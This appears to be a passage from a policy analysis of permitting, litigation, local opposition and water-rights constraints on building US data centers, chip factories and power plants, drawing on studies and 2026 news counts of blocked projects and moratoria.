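The Trump administration has gone much further for some kinds of energy. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced a plan to finish impact statements within a month, and the department approved one assessment after 14 days, according to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) states that the department's emergency procedures can permit energy and critical mineral projects in under 28 days. The 28 days is what the procedures allow, and nobody has published a median time for the reviews done under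 them. *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* (Gerard, 2026) points out that wind and solar developers haven't had the same help.

Agencies can also study a whole region or programme once and then do a shorter "tiered" review for each site. In Zapatka and Landau's data, a tiered impact statement took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for an ordinary one. The programme-wide study took 914 days, so a developer who had to wait for both would wait longer than for an ordinary statement. This approach could speed up a buildout if the government did the programme-wide study before companies applied. The samples are small, and only about 12 percent of the low-carbon assessments and impact statements were programme-wide or tiered.

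Speeding up a review may make a lawsuit more likely. In 2009 and 2010 the Obama administration put 34 renewable energy projects on a "fast track" so that they could qualify for stimulus money. Opponents sued over 10 solar and three wind projects of these, and complained that the hurry had led to poor studies and too little consultation with tribes. The agencies and developers won most of the cases.

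### How often opponents sue, and for how long

Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions ended up in court. Lawsuits are far more common for large solar and wind farms. Fraas, Joiner and colleagues (2025), in the Resources for the Future report *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, found lawsuits against 12 of the 32 solar projects and 8 of the 16 wind projects that had completed an impact statement. The two findings can both be right because nearly all NEPA decisions are small ones that nobody would bother to fight.

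The most-cited study of how these suits turn out is *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants lighter permitting rules. Its analysts, with lawyers from the firm Holland & Knight, collected 387 cases that federal appeals courts heard between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, so the institute concludes that the suits mostly cause delay. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal.

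The 4.2-year figure overstates the delay from a typical lawsuit because it includes the months before anyone sued and covers only cases that were appealed. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* criticized the study for missing the many suits that begin and end in district court. The Breakthrough Institute then widened its sample to more than 1,400 district and appeals court cases in *The Procedural Hangover*. In that sample, the median project spent 19 months in court, and 7 percent spent more than six years. Judges found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it in 26 percent of rulings.

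A lawsuit does not automatically stop construction. In Fraas and colleagues' sample, four of the 12 challenged solar projects were already producing power when the appeals courts made their final decisions. A developer who keeps building loses no time unless a judge orders a halt or cancels the permit. But building during a lawsuit risks a great deal of money, and some developers preferred to wait. Lawsuits seriously delayed six projects in the sample and contributed to the cancellation of another three.

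Opponents who sue usually do so soon after the approval. Of the 27 federal cases that Fraas and colleagues timed, 22 were filed within 120 days of the approval, so the 150-day filing limit in the BAAJA would have blocked at most five.

### Why sued and unsued projects are hard to compare

Fraas and colleagues also compared how long projects took to start operating after approval. In their corrected version from October 2025, solar and wind projects took an average of 41.2 months if they faced a court challenge and 40.9 months if they didn't. Taken at face value, this means lawsuits added about nine days on average.

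Those averages combine two large, opposite differences that cancel out. Wind farms that faced a lawsuit took about 16 months longer than other wind farms, while solar projects that faced one took about 15 months less than other solar projects. Lawsuits don't make solar farms easier to build, so the solar projects that faced them must differ from the others in some other way.

The fast-track programme probably explains why solar projects were both quick and controversial. Developers had to start construction by September 30, 2011 to qualify for federal loan guarantees, so they had a strong reason to build quickly. The rushed reviews that let them do so also attracted lawsuits.

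The bias can also run the other way, because the wind farms that were sued might have been slower anyway. Opponents are more likely to sue over a big project in sensitive habitat or near a sacred site, and such a project may need more design changes and permits even if nobody goes to court. Lawsuits may therefore not account for the whole 16 months. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) made a related criticism of the Breakthrough Institute's second study, which looks only at projects that ended up in court and so has no comparison group.

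The averages also leave out the three projects cancelled partly because of litigation, since those projects have no opening date. The data exclude companies that drop a promising site for fear of a lawsuit, or that spend an extra year on their study to make it harder to challenge. Fraas and colleagues considered their sample too small for a meaningful statistical analysis, and it can't settle the matter either way.

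Much of the delay to wind and solar projects appears to have nothing to do with federal environmental review under NEPA. According to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, 11 of 24 solar projects and 6 of 14 wind projects took more than four years to start operating after they had federal approval. Trouble with finance and grid connections probably explains part of that. Only a tenth of the solar capacity and under 4 percent of the wind capacity that developers installed in the study period went through NEPA review.

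### Data centers, chip factories and power plants

Federal review times reveal little about delays to the average data center. Law360's *The Expanding Litigation Front Against The Data Center Boom* describes the spread of lawsuits against data centers, many of them over land use. Some of the smaller cases in Fraas and colleagues' sample are a better guide to such disputes than the big federal ones. A neighbour's suit in state court delayed Coggon Solar in Iowa by several years, and the case was before the state's supreme court in April 2025. In California, a labour organisation challenged the local air permit for the Casa Diablo IV geothermal plant. The litigation and the repeated permitting work delayed the plant by about seven years. Both disputes involved state or local rules, which most data centers must also satisfy.

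The policy brief *No Permits, No Fabs* compared how long chip factories took to go from the start of construction to the start of production between 1990 and 2020. The average was 736 days in the United States, 690 in Europe and the Middle East, 654 in Taiwan and 584 in Japan. Permits are only one possible reason for the five-month gap between the United States and Japan, since countries also differ in their builders and suppliers. The comparison leaves out time spent on approvals before construction began.

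A large gas plant usually needs a major-source air permit, and the Clean Air Act gives the permitting agency a year to decide once the application is complete. A year is short compared with the multi-year backlog for large turbines.

Reactors take longer at every stage. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it almost four years later, in February 2012. Construction took more than eleven years, slowed in part by safety rules, and the reactors entered commercial service in July 2023 and April 2024. In 2026 the White House reported that the Energy Department had used a new categorical exclusion for advanced reactors five times. The exclusion shortens the environmental review, but a commercial plant still needs a safety licence.

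Transmission lines best fit the popular view that approvals take longer than construction. Developers proposed SunZia, a line of about 550 miles across New Mexico and Arizona, in 2006 and broke ground in 2023. It is an extreme case, even for a transmission line, which needs permission along its whole route.

### xAI's data center in Memphis

xAI built the fastest large project, its Colossus data center, without waiting for a new building or enough grid power. In June 2024 it announced that the data center would go in an empty Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis, Tennessee. Reusing the factory, which stood on industrial land, let the company skip most of the construction. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The first 100,000 processors were running by September, 122 days after work began.

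The turbines had no air permit. The Shelby County Health Department accepted that portable turbines didn't need one if they stayed in the same place for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, argued that the Clean Air Act had no such exemption and that so many turbines together were a major source of pollution. In spring 2025 it published aerial photographs that it said showed 35 turbines. Many neighbours live in Boxtown, a historically Black community that already had heavy industry nearby.

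xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. The department held a public hearing in April and issued the permit on July 2, by which time the data center had been running for about ten months. The later dispute over xAI's turbines in Southaven turned on the same kind of exemption.

By a rough estimate, xAI gained about two months by going ahead without waiting for the permit. The county took about six months to decide, while everything else at Colossus took four. The estimate assumes that the company would otherwise have applied on the day work began and that the review would have taken just as long. If the project had taken the more usual one to two years, a six-month review starting on the first day would have caused no delay.

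The same comparison makes xAI's choice look worse, because a two-month delay would have allowed a hearing and put legal limits on the exhaust before the turbines ran. But xAI probably couldn't have been sure in June 2024 that the review would take only six months, and a company that expects an open-ended wait has more reason to look for an exemption.

### When abolishing approvals would save time

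Few developers can get turbines as quickly as xAI did. Suppose a project needs 9 months for zoning, followed by 18 months of building. It also needs an air permit, which takes 12 months, and turbines, which take 30 months to arrive and 6 to install. The developer applies for both approvals and orders the turbines on the first day. Crews can install the turbines once they have arrived and the air permit has been issued, whether or not the building is finished.

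The building is ready in month 27, but the turbines don't run until month 36. If no approvals were required, the building would be ready in month 18, but the project would still take 36 months.

Now suppose the turbines arrive in 3 months. The air permit comes through in month 12 and the turbines are running by month 18, but the building still isn't ready until month 27. Without any approvals the project would take 18 months, so abolishing them would save 9.

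All of that saving comes from zoning. By-right zoning alone would shorten the project from 27 months to 18, while abolishing only the air permit would leave it at 27.

If machines made the other steps faster still, approvals would take up more and more of the schedule:

| Building | Turbine delivery | Turbine installation | Total with approvals | Total without approvals | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
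| 18 months | 30 months | 6 months | 36 months | 36 months | None |
| 18 months | 3 months | 6 months | 27 months | 18 months | 9 months (33%) |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | 15 months | 6 months | 9 months (60%) |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 13 months | 2 months | 11 months (85%) |

The air permit makes no difference in the first three rows but is the longest wait in the last. The rules are the same in all four rows, so the first row is a poor guide to how much delay they would cause in an industrial explosion.

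Lawsuits add delay in the same way. Suppose neighbours challenge the zoning decision and the developer waits for the verdict before building. If the case lasts 19 months, the median in the Breakthrough Institute's larger sample, the building is ready in month 46. The lawsuit delays the project by the full 19 months with fast turbines, but by only 10 with slow turbines, because the project would have spent the other 9 waiting for them anyway.

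## Local opposition to data centers, chip factories and power plants

The schedules above assume that a project eventually gets its approvals, but neighbours can get it refused or make the outcome so uncertain that the developer gives up. According to the best-known count, opponents in the United States blocked or delayed more data center investment in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

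### How opponents stop a project

Opponents' most direct method is to persuade elected officials to refuse a rezoning. In July 2026 the supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia, unanimously rejected a change to the county's land-use plan that would have opened the way for data centers on nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

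Opponents often stop or stall a project before it reaches a vote. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, studied 46 US projects that opponents stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. The developer withdrew before a vote in 20 cases, and officials formally denied only seven. Withdrawing can let a developer reapply sooner. Google withdrew its rezoning request in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before the decisive council vote in September 2025, which let it reapply after three months instead of the year required after a denial. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the supervisors voted 5–2 not to let another developer, Balico, withdraw, and then 6–1 to deny its rezoning.

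A by-right project needs no vote, so opponents try to change the zoning code. Prince William's supervisors voted unanimously in September 2026 to end automatic approvals for data centers (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). Neighbouring Loudoun County considered a rule that would have stopped 23 projects already protected under its old code, but the supervisors postponed the vote (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). Even a rezoning already granted may not last. The aldermen of Peculiar, Missouri, approved one for a $1.5 billion data center 6–0 in April 2024. Six months later, the board unanimously removed data centers from the city's zoning code after an outcry over a secrecy agreement that hid who would use the site.

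Councils can also declare a moratorium. If they keep extending it, the delay turns into something close to a veto.

In some places, residents can also take the decision away from officials by collecting signatures for a public vote. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of an ordinance that rezoned 838 acres for data centers needed 15,611 valid signatures and turned in 21,029, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A petition can have an effect without a public vote. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed its data center ordinance because waiting for a referendum would have suspended it for five months.

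Petitions often fail on technicalities. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked a legal description of the land. A judge in Missouri ruled that voters in Independence could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center.

Opponents can also try to recall local officials. *Data Centers*, a weekly briefing on local rules, reported that a drive to recall three city leaders in Piqua, Ohio, moved forward in September 2026 (Urbano, 2026). Opponents can sue as well, usually arguing that officials broke the law when they approved the project.

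### Amazon's data center in Warrenton, Virginia

Amazon bought land in Warrenton, a small town in Fauquier County, for $39 million and applied for a special use permit to build a data center there. The town's planning commission recommended denying the permit, but the town council approved it 4 to 3 in February 2023, after a hearing at which the actor Robert Duvall testified against it.

Under the schedules in the previous section, Amazon would have had its zoning approval by this point and could have started building. But a local civic group, Citizens for Fauquier County, kept opposing the project. Its side sued for records under Virginia's freedom of information law, with support from a national press-freedom organisation. The secrecy around the deal and the site's closeness to homes and a school became campaign issues.

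In November 2024, all four council members who had voted for Amazon's data center permit lost their seats, according to Gutierrez. The new council reversed the approval, and a Virginia circuit court then ruled that the permit was illegal. Amazon had won the only vote the law required, but more than two years after applying, it still had no data center.

Opponents in Warrenton had an organisation more than 50 years old, a famous neighbour and money for lawyers, advantages that other towns may lack. Gutierrez found that the communities around the 46 projects had a median household income of about $82,000, close to the national figure of $77,000. But only two of the 46 had the concentration of low-income residents that the EPA treats as a warning sign of environmental injustice. About nine of 46 randomly chosen places would have qualified, because the EPA sets the threshold so that a fifth of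 American neighbourhoods exceed it.

This could mean that poor communities usually lose, or that developers propose fewer projects there, since Gutierrez did not compare the 46 with places where opponents failed.

### Pauses and votes in 2026

By early August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Most of these were temporary pauses to write standards. Aton argues that local politics is harder for big technology companies than state politics, because they have to lobby hundreds of governments and satisfy many different sets of rules.

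New York was the first state to impose a statewide pause. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stopped the state from issuing environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that the pause lasts up to a year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no fixed deadline. The pause ends when the state finishes a general study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities.

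The pause may affect a lot of proposed capacity. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026) reports that nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May. The legislature had passed a stricter bill covering data centers starting at 20 megawatts, but Hochul had not signed it when she issued the order, according to Quartz (2026).

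Early results in June put voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, on track to approve California's first permanent ban on data centers by a wide margin (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Between June and late October, Californian local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans, according to LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

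Thomae (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* that dozens of North Carolina's local governments passed moratoria on data centers in the six months to June. Charlotte's, the largest, lasts 150 days. Activists there knocked on doors near one site and found that many residents had never heard of the project.

Developers had announced only a little over 20 new projects in North Carolina since the start of 2025, so some of those places adopted moratoria when no project had been proposed there. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" in November with no applications pending. Moratoria also tend to spare projects already under way. Lima, Ohio, exempted a Google data center already under construction from its 18-month pause. The number of moratoria therefore overstates how much construction they have stopped so far, though each one removes a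 place where a developer might have built next.

Voters have been even more hostile than councils. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote on large tax-financing districts, a subsidy that cities also use for data centers, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). By August 11, voters nationwide had decided only four local measures on data centers, and all four results favored tighter limits, according to Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American elections. By November 4, they had decided 47, and every result except one in North Dakota favored tighter limits, according to Ballotpedia's count in Newsweek's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

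These 47 places aren't a random sample, since measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry. Some of the measures were advisory or only required a public vote on future projects. But 46 out of 47 is still a lopsided result, and it came from Republican and Democratic towns alike. Of the 47 places, 21 were in Ohio (Whalen 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*).

More restrictions followed within days of the election. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027, and won't accept rezoning or building applications for data centers until then. Some other local governments decided against long pauses. Memphis, where xAI built Colossus, rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 tie in the autumn and then passed a 135-day one by 7–5. In Massena, New York, the town board voted down a moratorium, which cleared the way locally for a 400-megawatt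 project. A project that size would still have to wait for the state's pause to end unless it already had its permits or qualified for an exemption.

### What people object to

National polls show strong opposition, but their results vary. Fortune (2025) reported a September 2025 poll in which 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. Whalen writes that a 2026 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found only 11 percent would support an AI data center in their community. The two polls used different questions, so they do not show that support fell from 44 to 11 percent in a few months. The term "AI data center" may also put off people who would accept a data center. Gallup's figure of 71 percent opposed is easier to compare with the 59 percent in TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026), and both show a clear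 majority against.

A Pew Research Center survey from March 2026 found that more people thought data centers were bad than good for home energy costs, the environment and quality of life, according to EnkiAI (2026), a company blog. Gutierrez cites an analysis of press coverage by the data service Heatmap Pro, which found that water was the most common objection. Opponents raised it in more than 40 percent of contested projects in 2025, ahead of energy use and electricity prices. In the seven disputes that Gutierrez studied, the most consistent complaint was secrecy, including non-disclosure agreements with officials and shell companies that hid the real owner.

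Dislike of AI itself is harder to measure. An NBC exit poll in November found that 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. Press coverage and hearing records probably understate dislike of AI. A zoning board can refuse a project because of noise or water but has little legal basis for refusing one because AI might take people's jobs, so opponents who want to win have a reason to focus on noise or water.

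### Who counts the blocked projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Its total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports a lower figure for the second quarter, 45 projects worth $68 billion.

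Two other counts are lower because they leave out many delayed projects. Heatmap Pro found that developers cancelled 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Relae, the climate company that published Gutierrez's study when it was called Carbon Direct, counted 16 stopped projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026).

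| Who counted | Period | Projects | Size | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | — | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts | Cancelled |
| Relae | July–September 2025 | 7 | — | Stopped |
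| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

Opposition clearly grew between 2025 and 2026, but it may not have kept growing through 2026. The value of affected projects fell by nearly half from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, though it was still well above the 2025 average of $39 billion a quarter. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and then only to 843. Since then, the growth has been in moratoria and ballot measures.

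Officials also seem more willing to reject projects. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments denied seven and banned four through zoning, while developers withdrew five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). In Gutierrez's earlier sample, withdrawals outnumbered denials by almost three to one.

These figures share several weaknesses. The dollar amounts come from developers' announcements, and many of the projects had no financing or customers. A project that moves to another county still counts as blocked in the first one, while a site that a company quietly drops to avoid a fight may never be counted. Power would be a better measure than dollars, but Gutierrez's study has disclosed power figures for only 15 of its 46 projects, and those 15 total about 8.2 gigawatts. The compilers also have a commercial interest. Data Center Watch charges for its project-level data, and Gutierrez's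 study urges developers to invest in the community engagement that the company recommends.

### Whether opposition slows the total or only moves it

Because 2026 isn't over, the blocked projects can only be compared with forecasts of what the industry will build. S&P Global forecast that US data centers would need 82.3 gigawatts from utilities in 2026, 28 percent more than in 2025. That increase of about 18 gigawatts is nearly four times the capacity that Heatmap Pro found developers had cancelled in 2025. The comparison is rough, because most of the cancelled projects would not have opened in a single year. S&P Global's total is also far higher than the average power that data centers draw, so it probably includes capacity that utilities have to hold in reserve.

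A second, much worse forecast came from Sightline Climate, a data firm, which warned in February that as many as half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). It found 16 gigawatts planned worldwide and only 5 gigawatts under construction (Latitude Media, *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, 2026).

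Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline missed most of the real construction. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks sites through permit filings and satellite images. By their count, the two largest technology companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Over the six months to June 2026, which included Data Center Watch's record quarter, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of the big companies' own capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent, and its forecast for rented data centers by less than 5 percent.

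Their explanation is that opponents mostly stop planned projects that have no equipment on order and no grid connection. The companies that build the most hold land in many places. When one county turns hostile, they withdraw before a vote so that other counties can't cite a refusal, and move to a friendlier county. A single refusal can have little effect on the total amount built. In San Marcos, Texas, the city council turned down a $1.5 billion data center in February 2026, and two months later the county approved a different developer's project there, worth more than $10 billion.

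This is good evidence that opposition hardly slowed construction in 2026, but weak evidence about later years, because a project stopped at rezoning in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies, and published its revisions before New York's pause and the November votes.

Opposition can also delay well-funded projects. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a large campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with two gas-fired power systems. Each was designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major source of pollution. State regulators found that the two could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They received about 7,155 comments, ordered a hearing and moved their decision from April to July 2026. In late April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still needed a new gas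 pipeline. The state had refused in March to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. Local opposition slowed each step, though it was only one of several causes of the delay.

Whether companies can keep moving to new sites when towns refuse them depends on how many spare sites they have. Knuhtsen and colleagues put US requests for large grid connections at more than 1,000 gigawatts, over 50 times the growth that S&P Global expected in 2026. Most of those requests are speculative. In Texas, they dismiss 311 of about 410 gigawatts as phantom demand. If a quarter of the national total is real, that leaves 250 gigawatts. If the industry adds 18 gigawatts in the first year and doubles its additions every year,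 it will use up all 250 in the fourth year, even if no town refuses anything. If opponents closed off half of those sites, the industry would run out in the third year.

Local refusals have little visible effect today because companies have spare sites, but a very fast buildout would use those up. Companies would find new sites in the meantime, but they would face many more moratoria and bans across the country.

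### Chip factories and power plants

A data center brings few permanent jobs. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full time, compared with about 1,500 on site at the peak of construction. After construction, the people who gain are mostly taxpayers, who each benefit a little, and the landowner, who may have moved away. A company that hides its name until late in the process also can't recruit local allies.

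A chip factory has many more potential defenders than a data center. Micron, the American memory-chip maker, has promised about 9,000 jobs at its planned complex near Syracuse, New York, so thousands of households, a community college and local suppliers have reasons to support it at hearings. Chip plants can still face opposition. Residents of West Lafayette, Indiana, fought a rezoning for a chip-packaging plant that the South Korean company SK hynix wanted to build close to their homes, but the city council approved it in May 2025. No one seems to publish a count of blocked chip factories like the ones for data centers, and there are far fewer factories to count.

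Nuclear plants, like chip factories, can win local support. A reactor site employs hundreds of people for decades and often pays a large share of local taxes, so towns that already have one may want another. A town without one weighs the same benefits against fear of accidents and waste. Wind farms have support from the farmers who lease land for the turbines. Their neighbours see the same turbines but get no rent, which helps explain why opponents sued half of the wind projects in Fraas and colleagues' sample.

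Gas plants employ few people and pollute the air, so they have some of the same political problems as data centers. In Pittsylvania County, Balico proposed a data center campus with a 3,500-megawatt gas plant that would have been the second largest in the country. Three days before the vote in April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center released a Harvard study that estimated the plant's health costs at $625 million. Pittsylvania was one of the few poor communities in Gutierrez's study, and it defeated the proposal with help from regional and national groups.

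Power plant cancellations are much larger in total than data center cancellations. Developers dropped 1,891 US power projects in 2025, totaling 266 gigawatts, according to Bisnow's *Nearly 2,000 U.S. Power Projects Nixed This Year* (2025), which cites the energy tracker Cleanview. Clean energy accounted for 93 percent of the cancellations, and only 5 gigawatts were gas. These totals don't separate projects that neighbours stopped from those that failed for other reasons, and many of the projects were probably as speculative as the data centers in the grid queue. But refusing a wind or solar farm can also slow data centers, even in counties that welcome them, because they draw power from the grid the farm would have supplied.

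## Water rights and water permits in dry regions

Water is a common objection to AI infrastructure, and in dry regions it also has its own body of law. A company can own its land, win its rezoning and secure a grid connection, and still have no right to the water its cooling system needs. How much this could slow construction depends on how much water the buildings use, who can refuse to supply it, and what a company can do after a refusal.

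### Why the buildings need water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, and evaporating water is a cheap way to remove it. In a cooling tower, warm water from the building falls through moving outside air. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest before it returns to the building. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and top up the system. Most gas, coal and nuclear plants use water to condense steam. Chip factories have cooling towers too, and they need very pure water to rinse wafers between manufacturing steps.

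Withdrawal is all the water a site takes, and consumption is the part that doesn't come back, mostly because it evaporates. Water that goes down the drain can return to the river, where someone else can use it. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) collected company and academic figures for 65 data centers in a Pacific Institute brief, *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* The typical data center consumed 74 percent of what it withdrew, while American public water systems overall consume about 12 percent. A gallon sent to a data center therefore usually takes much more water from the river than a gallon sent to a town.

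Masanet (2026) warns in *Estimating data center water use* that the "closed-loop" cooling systems developers often promise may still use a lot of water. The loop that touches the chips is sealed, and filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data center takes no more water than three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. Most of the water is lost outdoors, where the building releases its heat, and even some equipment with a sealed outdoor loop sprays water over the pipes. To estimate a project's water use, a council needs to know what cooling equipment will be outside.

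### What 100 megawatts of servers would use

Engineers express cooling water in litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity that the servers use. Cooley and Shimabuku give about 1.8 for data centers built for AI, five times the 2023 average for all American data centers. For 100 megawatts of servers running around the clock, that comes to

100,000 kW × 24 h × 1.8 L/kWh = 4.32 million litres a day,

or about 1.1 million gallons. Over a year it is about 1,280 acre-feet. An acre-foot, the usual unit in the American West, covers an acre to a depth of one foot and equals 1.23 million litres.

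Alfalfa in the Arizona desert needs roughly six acre-feet of water per acre a year, so the same water would grow about 210 acres of it, a third of a square mile. Industry accounts for about 11 percent of Arizona's water demand, according to the University of Arizona Water Resources Research Center (2026), and mining and power plants make up three-quarters of that. Data centers share the rest, about 3 percent of state demand, with golf courses, parks, dairies and feedlots.

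The 1.8 is an estimate, and some large operators now report much less. Microsoft averaged 0.34 in the Americas in the year to June 2025, and Amazon reported 0.12 worldwide for 2025. Google's figure was 1.15, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*. These averages can't simply replace the 1.8, because they include sites in cool climates and a great deal of ordinary computing. Some companies also count withdrawals while others count consumption, and seven of the twenty largest operators publish nothing, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a summary of an Amazon-funded white paper on the researcher Jonathan Koomey's website.

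Worldwide averages are a particularly poor guide to water use in deserts. An older Microsoft table put its Arizona sites at 1.63, though the company says its Phoenix data centers improved by 23 percent in the latest year. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated evaporative cooling for liquid-cooled AI servers in 57 cities. The results ranged from 0.38 to 2.63 and were highest in hot, dry places.

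| Litres per kWh | Where the figure comes from | Acre-feet a year for 100 MW | Same water in alfalfa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Amazon, worldwide, 2025 | 85 | 14 acres |
| 0.34 | Microsoft, Americas, year to June 2025 | 240 | 40 acres |
| 1.15 | Google, 2025 | 820 | 135 acres |
| 1.63 | Microsoft, Arizona, older figure | 1,160 | 190 acres |
| 1.8 | Estimate for AI data centers | 1,280 | 210 acres |
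| 2.63 | Simulation, highest case | 1,870 | 310 acres |

### Trading water for electricity

A data center can cool itself without evaporating water, traditionally by running refrigeration machines and blowing air over hot pipes, but this takes more electricity. Suppose a site with 100 megawatts of servers needs 115 megawatts in total with evaporative cooling and 125 megawatts without it. The extra 10 megawatts add up to 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and power plants also consume water. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, cites an estimate that generating data centers' electricity consumes about 12 times as much water as cooling them on site.

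In this example, dry cooling still saves water overall. In Masanet's survey, power plants other than hydroelectric dams consume less than 5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. Even at 5 litres, generating the extra electricity would consume 1.2 million litres a day, while the site would save 4.3 million. If the site had been using only 0.34 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would save about 0.8 million litres a day, and dry cooling would increase total water consumption if the power plants consumed close to 5 litres per kilowatt-hour.

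Developers care more about the 10 megawatts that evaporative cooling saves. A company with a 125-megawatt grid connection could run 100 megawatts of servers with dry cooling or almost 109 with evaporative cooling. When power is the bottleneck, using water therefore allows nearly 9 percent more computing.

Newer chips make this choice easier. If the liquid reaching the servers can be as warm as 45°C, outside air alone can cool it for 99.5 percent of the year on about 77 percent of the world's land, according to Zhang and colleagues. At 49°C, this works in every climate zone they studied. Nvidia has indicated that its Rubin chips may accept 45°C water. However, current chips draw more power when they run warmer. In 2024, Microsoft introduced a data center design for AI that evaporates no water for cooling, according to Priest and Solomon in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity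 while scaling for growth*.

Another option is to use water only on hot days. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the median site used 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour if it sprayed water whenever the outside air was above 1°C, and only 0.03 if it waited until 30°C. This does less to relieve the town's pipes, which must carry enough water for the hottest day, when the site can still need a lot and other demand is also high. According to Cooley and Shimabuku, a data center's peak demand can be 3 to 30 times its average, compared with less than 3 times for a hospital.

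### Who may take the water

Most western U.S. states allocate river water by prior appropriation. Each right dates from when its holder first put the water to use, and in a shortage holders of older rights receive their full amount before holders of newer ones receive anything. Suppose a farm has a 1905 right to 60 units, a city has a 1950 right to 30, and a data center has a 2026 right to 20. If the river carries only 80 units in a dry year, the farm gets 60, the city gets 20 and the data center gets none. Most eastern states instead let owners of land along a river make reasonable use of its water, often with a permit.

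A newcomer in the West tries to buy an old water right, which keeps its priority date when it is sold. State officials review the change, and other users can object that it would harm them. Usually the buyer gets only the water that the seller consumed. If a farm diverts 1,000 acre-feet and its crops use 600, the other 400 drain back to the river, where neighbours downstream depend on them. A data center that evaporates all its water could therefore acquire only 600 acre-feet.

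Federal permitting reform has little effect on water rights and withdrawal permits because states decide who may take water. The BAAJA changed parts of the Clean Water Act, but federal agencies mainly regulate discharges into water.

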